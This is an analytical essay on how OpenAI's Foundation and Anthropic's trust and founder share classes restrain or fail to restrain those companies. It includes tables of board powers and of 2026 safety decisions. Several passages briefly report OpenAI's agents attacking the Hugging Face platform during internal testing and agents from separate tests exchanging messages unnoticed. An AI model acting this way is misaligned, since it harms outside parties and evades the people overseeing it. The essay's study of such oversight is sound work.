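A charity's directors must use its property for the charity's purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. Control of a business worth about $500bn was among the most valuable property OpenAI's nonprofit had. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over the nonprofit because it was incorporated there. She represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. xAI had no such supervisor when it gave up its benefit status.

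This supervision partly addresses Fried and Reiter's complaint that guardians are agents without principals. If OpenAI's guardians neglect the public, an elected official can take them to court. But that official is elected by only one state's voters and cannot choose the guardians.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025). Delaware announced largely the same terms the next day. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

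| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints and can remove the company's directors; can block actions on safety and security grounds |
| Mission or profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
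| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above investors' caps | Reportedly worth $30bn, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130bn, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Artificial general intelligence | The nonprofit would govern it | No special right | No special right |

Not For Private Gain considers the settlement much better than the proposal but weaker than the old structure. The nonprofit received a larger stake in place of its claim on profits above the caps. That claim would have been worth most if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive through its warrant, so outsiders could not tell whether the exchange was fair.

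### The Foundation's powers over the company

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors a year, but only by a two-thirds vote. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. On those figures, the other shareholders could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft, whether or not the Foundation's shares counted in the vote.

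The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the business or material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to weaken the Foundation's special rights or, with limited exceptions, to create other shares that carry a vote on directors. Investors therefore cannot take control by having the company issue them new voting shares.

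However, the Foundation can give up its Class N shares. The California memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. The board must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material reduction in its rights.

Not For Private Gain objects that the mission-only rule for safety and security issues does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Lobbying against a safety law could make AI more dangerous without counting as a safety decision under OpenAI's rules.

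The Foundation's financial stake gives it a reason to favour growth. In the earlier example of a $1tn company, a dangerous release earned $20bn but had a 1% chance of destroying the company. A 26% owner would expect to gain $5.2bn and lose $2.6bn. The warrant may strengthen this incentive, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the Foundation towards speed.

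Foundation directors do not receive this money themselves, and the mission-only rule forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety issues. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so the rule should exclude its gains too. But a director could argue that those gains count as part of the mission because they would pay for medical research that benefits humanity.

### What the attorneys general can still do

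Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. If OpenAI proposes a transaction that requires notice, the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over it.

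These rights make it harder for OpenAI to dismantle the structure quietly, but 21 days' notice does not give an attorney general the power to veto a change. An attorney general who opposed one would probably have to persuade a court that it broke the agreement or breached the directors' duties. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the guardians let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Those reasons would be difficult to prove if the directors had recorded a plausible argument that the release served the mission.

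Bonta's office has shown some willingness to act. It announced an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring.

### How the committee could halt a release

Suppose OpenAI had built the model from the earlier example, which finds flaws in the software of hospitals and banks, and its managers wanted to give everyone access. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would first need to know what the model could do. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information the company's directors regularly receive and anything else they are given on safety and security.

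If that were not enough, the Foundation could ask for access to the model, the research behind it and the employees who tested it. The company must provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The committee could then ask for more tests, which might delay the release without a formal order. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

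If the results still worried the committee, it could require stronger safeguards or halt the release, even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Managers could argue that a delay would leave hospitals exposed to criminals, since that concerns the mission, but they could not ask the committee to weigh the lost revenue.

The committee's power before release is less clear. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development but specifies only a power to halt releases. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. By September 2026 OpenAI had published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a power that applied only to releases would have come too late.

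Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sit on the committee. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* also lists Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman as members, but the announcement the wiki checked confirms only that they were on the Foundation's board.

If the company's managers or directors ignored a halt, they would probably breach the contract. Investors could vote to remove some of the company's directors, but none of the Foundation's. The Foundation's board is a greater threat to the committee, because the committee is part of that board. The memorandum requires advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority, but not his consent. A majority of the Foundation's board could therefore probably weaken the committee, and most of the board's members also help run the company.

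### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Only Kolter and Christiano serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The settlement required a second such director by late October 2026, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline.

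The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors may mean little if the same people sit on both boards and would have to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain adds that if most of these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the arrangement chiefly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Investors would then have less power over management, with no benefit to the public.

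OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The Ben & Jerry's dispute gives this argument some weight, because that company's board and chief executive publicly disagreed about what it had decided. But Kolter can follow discussions at OpenAI's company as a nonvoting observer. More Foundation directors could do the same, which would keep the boards in touch while reducing the conflict the overlap creates.

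The mission-only rule should also help, since directors have the same duty on safety on either board. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both. But directors still have to decide which issues count as safety, and business ties may affect that decision. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain, and *OpenAI Report Card* says that Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. The company's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence. A board meant to resist commercial pressure would be more convincing with fewer of these ties, though they do not prove bias.

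### Can part-time directors know enough?

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he withheld information. Kolter's right to attend meetings of the company's board guards against managers informing the board but not the committee, though it does not help if they inform neither. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. By September OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier security failures.

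Staff who worked for the committee could look for such problems themselves. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had such staff, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". If the committee relies on the company's staff for evidence, it is asking them to report on their own and their colleagues' work.

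The Foundation can fix this without new powers, because the settlement already entitles it to the company's people and technology. Christiano's appointment to the board also helps. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training language models with human feedback. When he joined the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). He is unlikely to approve a model merely because he cannot follow the technical argument. But he is one more part-time expert and cannot replace a permanent staff. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

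### Would the guardians use their powers?

Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats when he returned, which may discourage their successors from challenging him. The company also changed its rules in October 2025, so that dismissing a chief executive now requires two-thirds of its nonemployee directors rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this account of the change to court documents from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk.

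The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three nonemployee directors voted against him. It protects him more on a larger board. If the company's board consists of the nine directors who also sit on the Foundation's board, three of the eight nonemployees could block his dismissal. The Foundation could overcome their opposition by replacing the company's directors, but that would be a much more drastic step.

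The committee can take the milder step of delaying a model without dismissing anyone. Employees who would threaten to resign if their chief executive were fired may accept three more months of testing. Kolter testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. That is encouraging, but outsiders don't know what the delays cost, so they cannot tell whether managers would accept one that threatened a year's revenue.

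People who disagree about the Foundation's power often look at different things, some at its formal authority and others at how it has used that authority. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware wrote in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) that the settlement "ensures a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests remains in control". He is right about control on paper, though the nonprofit's mission covers all of humanity, not only Americans. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony that the committee had delayed models weakens that claim but does not refute it, because managers may have been willing to wait anyway.

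Fried and Reiter have almost the opposite concern from Weissman. They believe another breakdown is still possible because investors still cannot remove the Foundation's directors. Overlapping boards and business ties make a sudden revolt less likely today, but a later Foundation board would have the same legal power to replace the company's entire board at once.

### What a stock market listing would change

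In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reported that by early December OpenAI was planning a 2027 listing but still had no date. Its revenue was running about 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told employees that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

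Selling ordinary shares would not cancel the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake and therefore its weight in any shareholder vote to remove a director. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter and no proposal that would have required notice to the attorneys general.

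A stock market listing would also make the committee's decisions more visible. If the committee halted a major model, the share price could fall within minutes, reducing the value of employees' shares.

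## Who controls Anthropic since its stock market listing?

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, a step OpenAI is still considering. Anyone can now buy its shares, but a trust elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders have a majority of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. The founders received their extra votes only at the listing. Fried and Reiter called Anthropic's trustees "partly insulated" six months earlier, before the founders had those votes.

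### The trust before the listing

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman that November, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees could only choose directors. Anthropic's stockholders also had a way to overrule the trustees.

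The trust's power to appoint directors was meant to grow in stages, until it covered a majority of the board by September 2027. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, has traced its progress. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. That majority ended 38 days later, on 22 May, when Jay Kreps left the board and the remaining directors were split evenly between the trust's appointees and the others.

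Anthropic therefore met its deadline more than a year early. But for most of the trust's first three years, its appointees could not have outvoted the other directors. Kreps's departure also showed that a single resignation can end a one-seat majority until the trustees find a replacement.

According to Longterm Wiki, stockholders had two ways to use the kill switch against the trust until November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and some non-voting stock, so holders of just over a quarter of the votes could block it. The other required a majority of the founders' shares and a majority of the preferred stock, the type that early investors usually buy.

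Fried and Reiter saw the kill switch as an advantage for Anthropic, since OpenAI's investors had no such remedy. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of their paper, Anthropic was a better model than OpenAI but had not removed the underlying tension between investors and mission.

### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes, which they had never had before, to help protect them from outside shareholders. The table combines the description in Anthropic's S-1 with details from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

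| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
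| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects and removes a majority of directors but has no vote on general matters | No |

"General matters" include electing the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more stock, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts at each vote. If the company doubled the number of Class A shares, each one would count for half as much.

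The seven founders decide how to vote the Class F share through Founder LLC, where each has one vote. Any four can therefore normally control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need the support of only two other members. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

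Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which examines the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If they cannot agree, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, provided enough members take part. Public investors therefore have real influence on general matters only when the founders are divided. For example, if six founders remained and split three to three, and 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would too.

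The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million for each founder, including some options and other stock awards. If the founders' shares together carried a tenth of all Class A votes, the founders would have about 55% of the company's total votes.

### The trustees and the directors

Founder LLC and the Class A shareholders elect three of the board's directors, including both Amodeis, and the other four are the trust's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

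In late October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Lichtenberg names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than six months when the shares began trading. Lichtenberg does not list Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January.

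Sitting trustees consult the company when they choose new ones, so managers can try to influence who will oversee them, though they don't make the final decision. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and Lichtenberg's short descriptions of the four trustees mention no work in AI safety research. That may matter less than it seems, because trustees choose directors and do not approve models, but they still need to recognise a director who is neglecting a technical danger.

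The board has its own safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it belongs to the company's own board, so it gives the trust another source of scrutiny but has no independent authority.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the trust, elects most of its directors. Controlled companies do not need a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. The trust's power was designed to check managers, but it has also allowed one of them to help select board candidates. Only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees.

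### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would have to act through the four directors they had elected. Those four could dismiss him against the wishes of the other three if a simple majority of the board were enough. But if one of the four refused, the trustees would need support from a director they had not chosen.

The trustees could also remove the reluctant director and elect someone more willing, but this would take time and make the conflict obvious to the founders. With only four trustees in office, they might split two to two over whether to do it.

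If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, he might keep much of his influence. The trust cannot remove him from the board, because he holds one of the seats it does not control. Founder LLC can expel a member who quits the company, sells too many shares or loses his job for "cause", according to the Straits Times. Amodei and the directors could therefore fight over whether his dismissal was for cause, since that might decide whether he kept his vote in Founder LLC.

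If he lost that vote, the other six founders would still control the Class F share. They could refuse to work with his successor or campaign among the staff for his return. Altman's supporters did much the same at OpenAI, where the staff had no formal say. At Anthropic, founders and employees may have enough votes to overrule the trust.

### If public shareholders wanted to end PBC status

If some public shareholders decided that Anthropic would earn more as an ordinary company, they would have to change its charter to end its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose such a change before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's four directors could refuse to do so.

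If the board proposed the change, the founders could defeat it. Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders own some of those shares. To pass it, public shareholders would need the support of at least four founders, or a deadlock inside Founder LLC.

The same rules restrain the founders. They have enough votes to approve an ordinary change to the charter, but they elect only three of the seven directors and cannot make the other four propose one. Such a change would therefore need the agreement of both the trust and the founders, unless the founders could first end the trust's powers.

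If they did agree, public shareholders could not stop them. People who bought shares because of Anthropic's mission have no more power over its legal status than people who want that status abolished.

### If founders and employees wanted to overrule the trust

Some means of ending the trust's power appears to have survived the listing. KSL reports that Anthropic's filing allows for the possibility that the Class T stock "goes away", in an effort to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to Libnanews, the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the Class T arrangement, though Libnanews does not list them. Thezvi goes further, saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

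These accounts do not establish how large a majority the founders and employees would need. They also leave it unclear whether "overrule" means ending the trust's powers altogether or reversing a particular decision, such as the removal of a director. The ability to end the trust's powers would be a kill switch in Fried and Reiter's sense, though the ability to reverse a particular decision could be almost as useful to founders who wanted to save a colleague's job.

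Class E stock may explain why employees matter. It has no financial value and carries votes on only a few subjects, so Anthropic must have wanted employees to have a say on something in particular. That could well be the trust's powers, which would fit thezvi's reading. If so, employees could check the founders, who would need their support to remove the trustees.

Public investors have a much weaker position. If the rule for ending the trust's powers counts votes the same way as on general matters, they cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. If Anthropic had also kept the old 75% threshold, the founders would have 50.1% and need another 24.9 points, or about half of the Class A votes, so public investors could block them. Public investors could end the trust's powers alone only if the rule excluded the Class F share.

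Employees are not neutral in a dispute between founders and trustees. Many own shares or options, so withholding a profitable model would cost them money. They may also trust founders they work with every day more than trustees they have never met. OpenAI's staff got Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff might be able to get the same result with a vote, which would be far less dangerous for the company but make the trust easier to defeat.

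But some employees joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety. They might support a trust that stopped a reckless release, particularly if the trustees explained their reasons better than OpenAI's directors did. The trustees would then rely on persuading the staff as well as on their legal powers.

### If most founders had left

The founders' control can end if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process would take about 18 months. The arrangement could also end if Founder LLC is dissolved.

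Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the three directors the trust does not choose. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep electing the other four. Thezvi concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic, although formally it would still act only by choosing directors.

The board would also be split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once commonly used such staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies now elect all their directors every year. At Anthropic, a bidder who bought every Class A share might have to wait years to fill all three available seats, and would still face a majority chosen by the trust.

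It is less clear what would happen to the kill switch, which depends on the conditions for amending Class T. If the founders' votes no longer counted toward it, public shareholders might regain some of the power they lack today. If the rule gave employees the decisive vote, they could become the only group able to rescue or remove the trustees.

The founders may also be able to delay this outcome. According to the Straits Times, the draft prospectus counted founders "or their successors" in determining when the founders' control would start to end. If the final terms let founders choose successors, their influence could continue long after they retired. They could also try to change the trust while they still had the votes, if they expected to lose control.

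### Are the trustees still "partly insulated"?

Founders and many employees own shares, so they are literally investors. If they can end the trust's powers, Fried and Reiter's description is still technically correct.

However, it gives the wrong impression of who has the power. Unless the Class T rules give public shareholders their own way to overrule the trustees, the trustees are fully insulated from them and only partly insulated from insiders. Before the listing, the kill switch could protect investors from trustees who misused their authority. Now it seems to work only if the founders also want to use it.

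The founders share some interests with other investors, since they too would lose money if the trustees damaged the business. But they might also turn against the trustees for trying to dismiss a founder, even if the dismissal would benefit investors. If the founders and trustees made the same costly mistake, outside investors could not correct it.

The founders' financial interest could also shrink without reducing their power. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Their combined 10% stake is worth nearly $150bn at the offer price, and the pledge would leave them with about $30bn, or more than $4bn each. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2% of the company and control 50.1% of its general votes.

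This would make the founders a little more like guardians, since they would have less to gain from profit. But guardians are supposed to check the people running the company, and most of the founders still work there. Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of their knowledge and motives, but they would still be judging their own decisions.

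### Protection from the market and power for the founders

The new structure strongly protects Anthropic from market pressure. Nelson Peltz won a seat on Unilever's board during the Ben & Jerry's dispute. At Anthropic, an activist investor could win election to the board only if the founders agreed or were deadlocked, and could not win a majority of seats while the trust kept its powers. If the directors delayed a model for six months, shareholders could sell their shares but could not replace the board.

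Founder control of this kind is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two or more classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest investors need not lose money when founders keep control. But the gap may arise because founders of unusually promising companies find it easier to demand extra votes, and share prices do not measure safety.

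Anthropic also spreads control more widely than SpaceX or Meta, where one person holds most of the votes. At Anthropic, four founders have to agree, but they still cannot directly choose most of the board. A founder who wanted to take a reckless risk might have to convince several colleagues who understand the technology as well as he does.

These seven co-founders may not be much of a check on one another. They left OpenAI together and have stayed united since founding Anthropic. Two are siblings, one of whom is chief executive while the other chairs the board. The seven are likely to share assumptions about which risks are acceptable and how much good the company does by staying ahead of its rivals.

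A rule that lets founders and employees overrule the trust is hard to reconcile with the idea that people without a financial stake should hold Anthropic to its promises. If directors chosen by the trustees blocked a dangerous but profitable release, founders and employees who stood to gain from it could try to overrule the trust. Outside investors could not force them to do so, but would not have to if the founders and employees also wanted the release.

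The listing left Anthropic better protected from outsiders who might put profit first, but more dependent on its founders' judgement. This is good for the mission if the founders stay cautious as the stakes rise, but bad for it if they change their minds, which is the situation the trust was supposed to help with.

### What public investors agreed to

In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote or an election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". It called this structure novel and said no public company offered a direct precedent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

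The prospectus also describes possible drawbacks. The structure could make it harder for outsiders to buy the company or remove its directors, even when shareholders would welcome the change. The trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have interests that differ from those of other stockholders. Anthropic may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to pursue its public benefit, NDTV Profit reports. The Straits Times quotes a warning that Anthropic's decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Because that warning covers the long term, the company did not promise that caution would eventually be profitable.

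These warnings weaken the complaint that mission-driven governance takes investors by surprise. Public buyers accepted one vote per share, a minority of the votes for as long as the founders' arrangement lasts, and a board that may put other people's interests ahead of theirs. They still valued the company at more than $2tn on its first day. That price suggests they expected the arrangement to cost them little, either because they had confidence in the founders or because they doubted the trust would ever insist on an expensive sacrifice.

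## Have guardians restrained their companies in practice?

Some investors doubt that Anthropic's trustees will ever insist on an expensive sacrifice. Many academics share their view that guardians will do too little to prevent drift, which Fried and Reiter call the standard critique.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to choose between caution and speed several times, so this prediction can now be compared with some real decisions.

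### The original theory of drift

The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Hart and Zingales. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they imagine a founder who sells her company to the public and hopes it will stay "clean". The clean company makes a profit of $100 and causes no pollution, while a dirty version would make $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage.

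Shareholders care about pollution to different degrees. Each gives it a weight, λ, between 0 (it doesn't matter) and 1 (it matters as much as money), and votes to keep the company clean if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage.

With these figures, a shareholder votes for the clean option if 100 exceeds 150 − 60λ, which means λ must be above 5/6. If every shareholder cared that much, they would win any vote on pollution, but they might still sell the company to someone who plans to pollute.

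Suppose a bidder offers $110 for the company and announces that, if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $105. If the bid fails, shareholders who sold can buy their shares back at the old price of $100. If it succeeds, they have received $110 instead of $105. They do better by selling in both cases, and none of them feels responsible, because no small holding is likely to decide the result. The bidder then makes $40 by turning the company dirty. Nobody has a similar reason to clean up a dirty company, since a buyer who paid $150 for it would own a business that earns $100.

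Hart and Zingales admit that this kind of takeover has become much harder in the United States. Delaware courts have made it harder to force shareholders to sell at a low price, and common takeover defences effectively require a bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales still expect some drift, because many directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, which the two consider a mistake.

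OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked takeovers, since a bidder who bought every ordinary share of either company still could not choose most of its directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the companies should have worried less about shareholders than about "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. Superstakeholders can withdraw something the company cannot operate without, while ordinary shareholders can only vote or sell.

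### Capital and computing power

AI developers need enormous sums, and in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, Tallarita (2024) doubts that investors will provide them without asking for some control in return. Even without formal control, investors can influence a startup because it raises money in rounds. An investor who dislikes the company's caution can stay out of the next round or set conditions for joining it.

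Most of the startups that venture capital funds back fail, so the funds depend on a few very large successes to make up for the rest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that this encourages them to favour high-risk strategies. If a reckless release ruined an AI company, a fund would lose its stake, but that already happens with most of its investments.

Computing power can be harder to replace than money. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

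Anthropic is less dependent on any single investor now that it can sell shares to the public. Thezvi calculates that it has raised $141bn and still has $131bn. But he estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, compared with the Los Angeles Times' figure of $500bn. On either figure, Anthropic will need a great deal of revenue to meet those commitments, and it earns that revenue by releasing models. A director who wants to withhold a model therefore has to consider how Anthropic would pay for the computing power, even if no investor objects.

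### Business partners

Microsoft, Google and Amazon supply AI developers with computing power as well as money. Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology or a bigger market for their own products. A limit on investors' profits, like the one OpenAI used to have, does little to restrain such a partner, because it can give up part of its return on the shares and still benefit from selling more cloud computing.

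Partners have their own shareholders to satisfy. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Microsoft's share price fell noticeably on the news of Altman's dismissal, and Samsung lost more than $120bn in value because investors feared it was losing the AI race. If an AI developer's delay can hurt its partner's share price, the partner's managers have a reason to press for speed. They may not need to make threats, because the guardians already know that the partner owns the servers.

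### Employees paid in shares

Startups pay their staff partly in shares because they are short of cash. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains how this makes employees more willing to take risks. Someone who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, because they gain nothing extra if a gamble succeeds and could lose their job if it fails. Shares let employees profit from a successful gamble. AI researchers also have less fear of losing a job than most people, because they are in such demand.

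Employees can make life-changing sums by selling their shares. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80bn, up from $29bn a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1m at the earlier price would have been worth about $2.8m.

A company could try to reverse this incentive by giving employees more shares if it met safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The company could instead pay staff in cash raised through bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, or through low-interest loans that convert into shares if it abandons that mission. Both would make departing from the mission expensive for shareholders, but few lenders are likely to accept such terms for the amounts an AI developer needs.

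### Founders nobody can replace

Some chief executives have more power than their position gives them. *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the law professors Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur, refers to research on "superstar CEOs", who draw their power from investors, the media and loyal employees. Guardians who challenge such a chief executive may face pressure from investors, partners and staff at once.

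Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, conclude that companies which combine a profit motive with a public mission have the weaknesses of both businesses and nonprofits without the strengths of either. They say that directors who represent the public have mostly symbolic power because they lack shareholders' backing, financial leverage and organisational resources. One of their main pieces of evidence is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. It supports their argument, but the directors' own mistakes also explain much of what happened that week.

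Weiss adds that guardians may give way even if they want exactly what the public wants. If resisting would destroy the company and leave the public worse off, giving way is the right choice. But guardians could make that choice ten times, correctly each time, and end up with little of the mission left.

Hart and Zingales are somewhat more optimistic about boards that choose like-minded successors. They say such boards have usually kept charitable foundations faithful to their founders' wishes, although the Ford Foundation is an exception. They expect the method to work less well in a business, because it also protects incompetent managers. Foundation-owned companies seem to do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that Anthropic's trustees, with their one-year terms, will feel that way.

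### Seven decisions in 2026

If guardians do too little, we would expect companies to relax their rules when the rules become expensive, pauses to be short or cheap, and guardians to rarely overrule managers. The table covers six decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic and one at Meta, which has no guardians. Guardians do most of their work in private, so they may have acted even where the entry is "No public evidence".

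| Decision | Who decided | Cost to the company | Did it last? | Did a guardian act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Management and the board | None; it gained freedom | Yes | The trust had a right to be consulted; its advice is not public |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February) | Management | Government business | It held past the Pentagon's deadline and the penalties that followed | No public evidence |
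| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and some training (summer) | The company, after security incidents | Undisclosed | The training pause lasted several weeks | No public evidence |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The company, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks of training; a longer wait for its largest run | It ended by 28 August | No public evidence |
| OpenAI pauses most work with its strongest models (September) | The company, after another security failure | Undisclosed | OpenAI set a condition for resuming but no date | No public evidence |
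| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The company, after internal tests | Undisclosed | It cancelled the October release; later plans are unclear | No public evidence |
| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | The company, according to Zuckerberg | Undisclosed | Unclear | Meta has no guardians |

Press reports credit the company as a whole with the four decisions that followed security incidents or internal tests. They do not show whether managers acted alone or a board committee told them to act.

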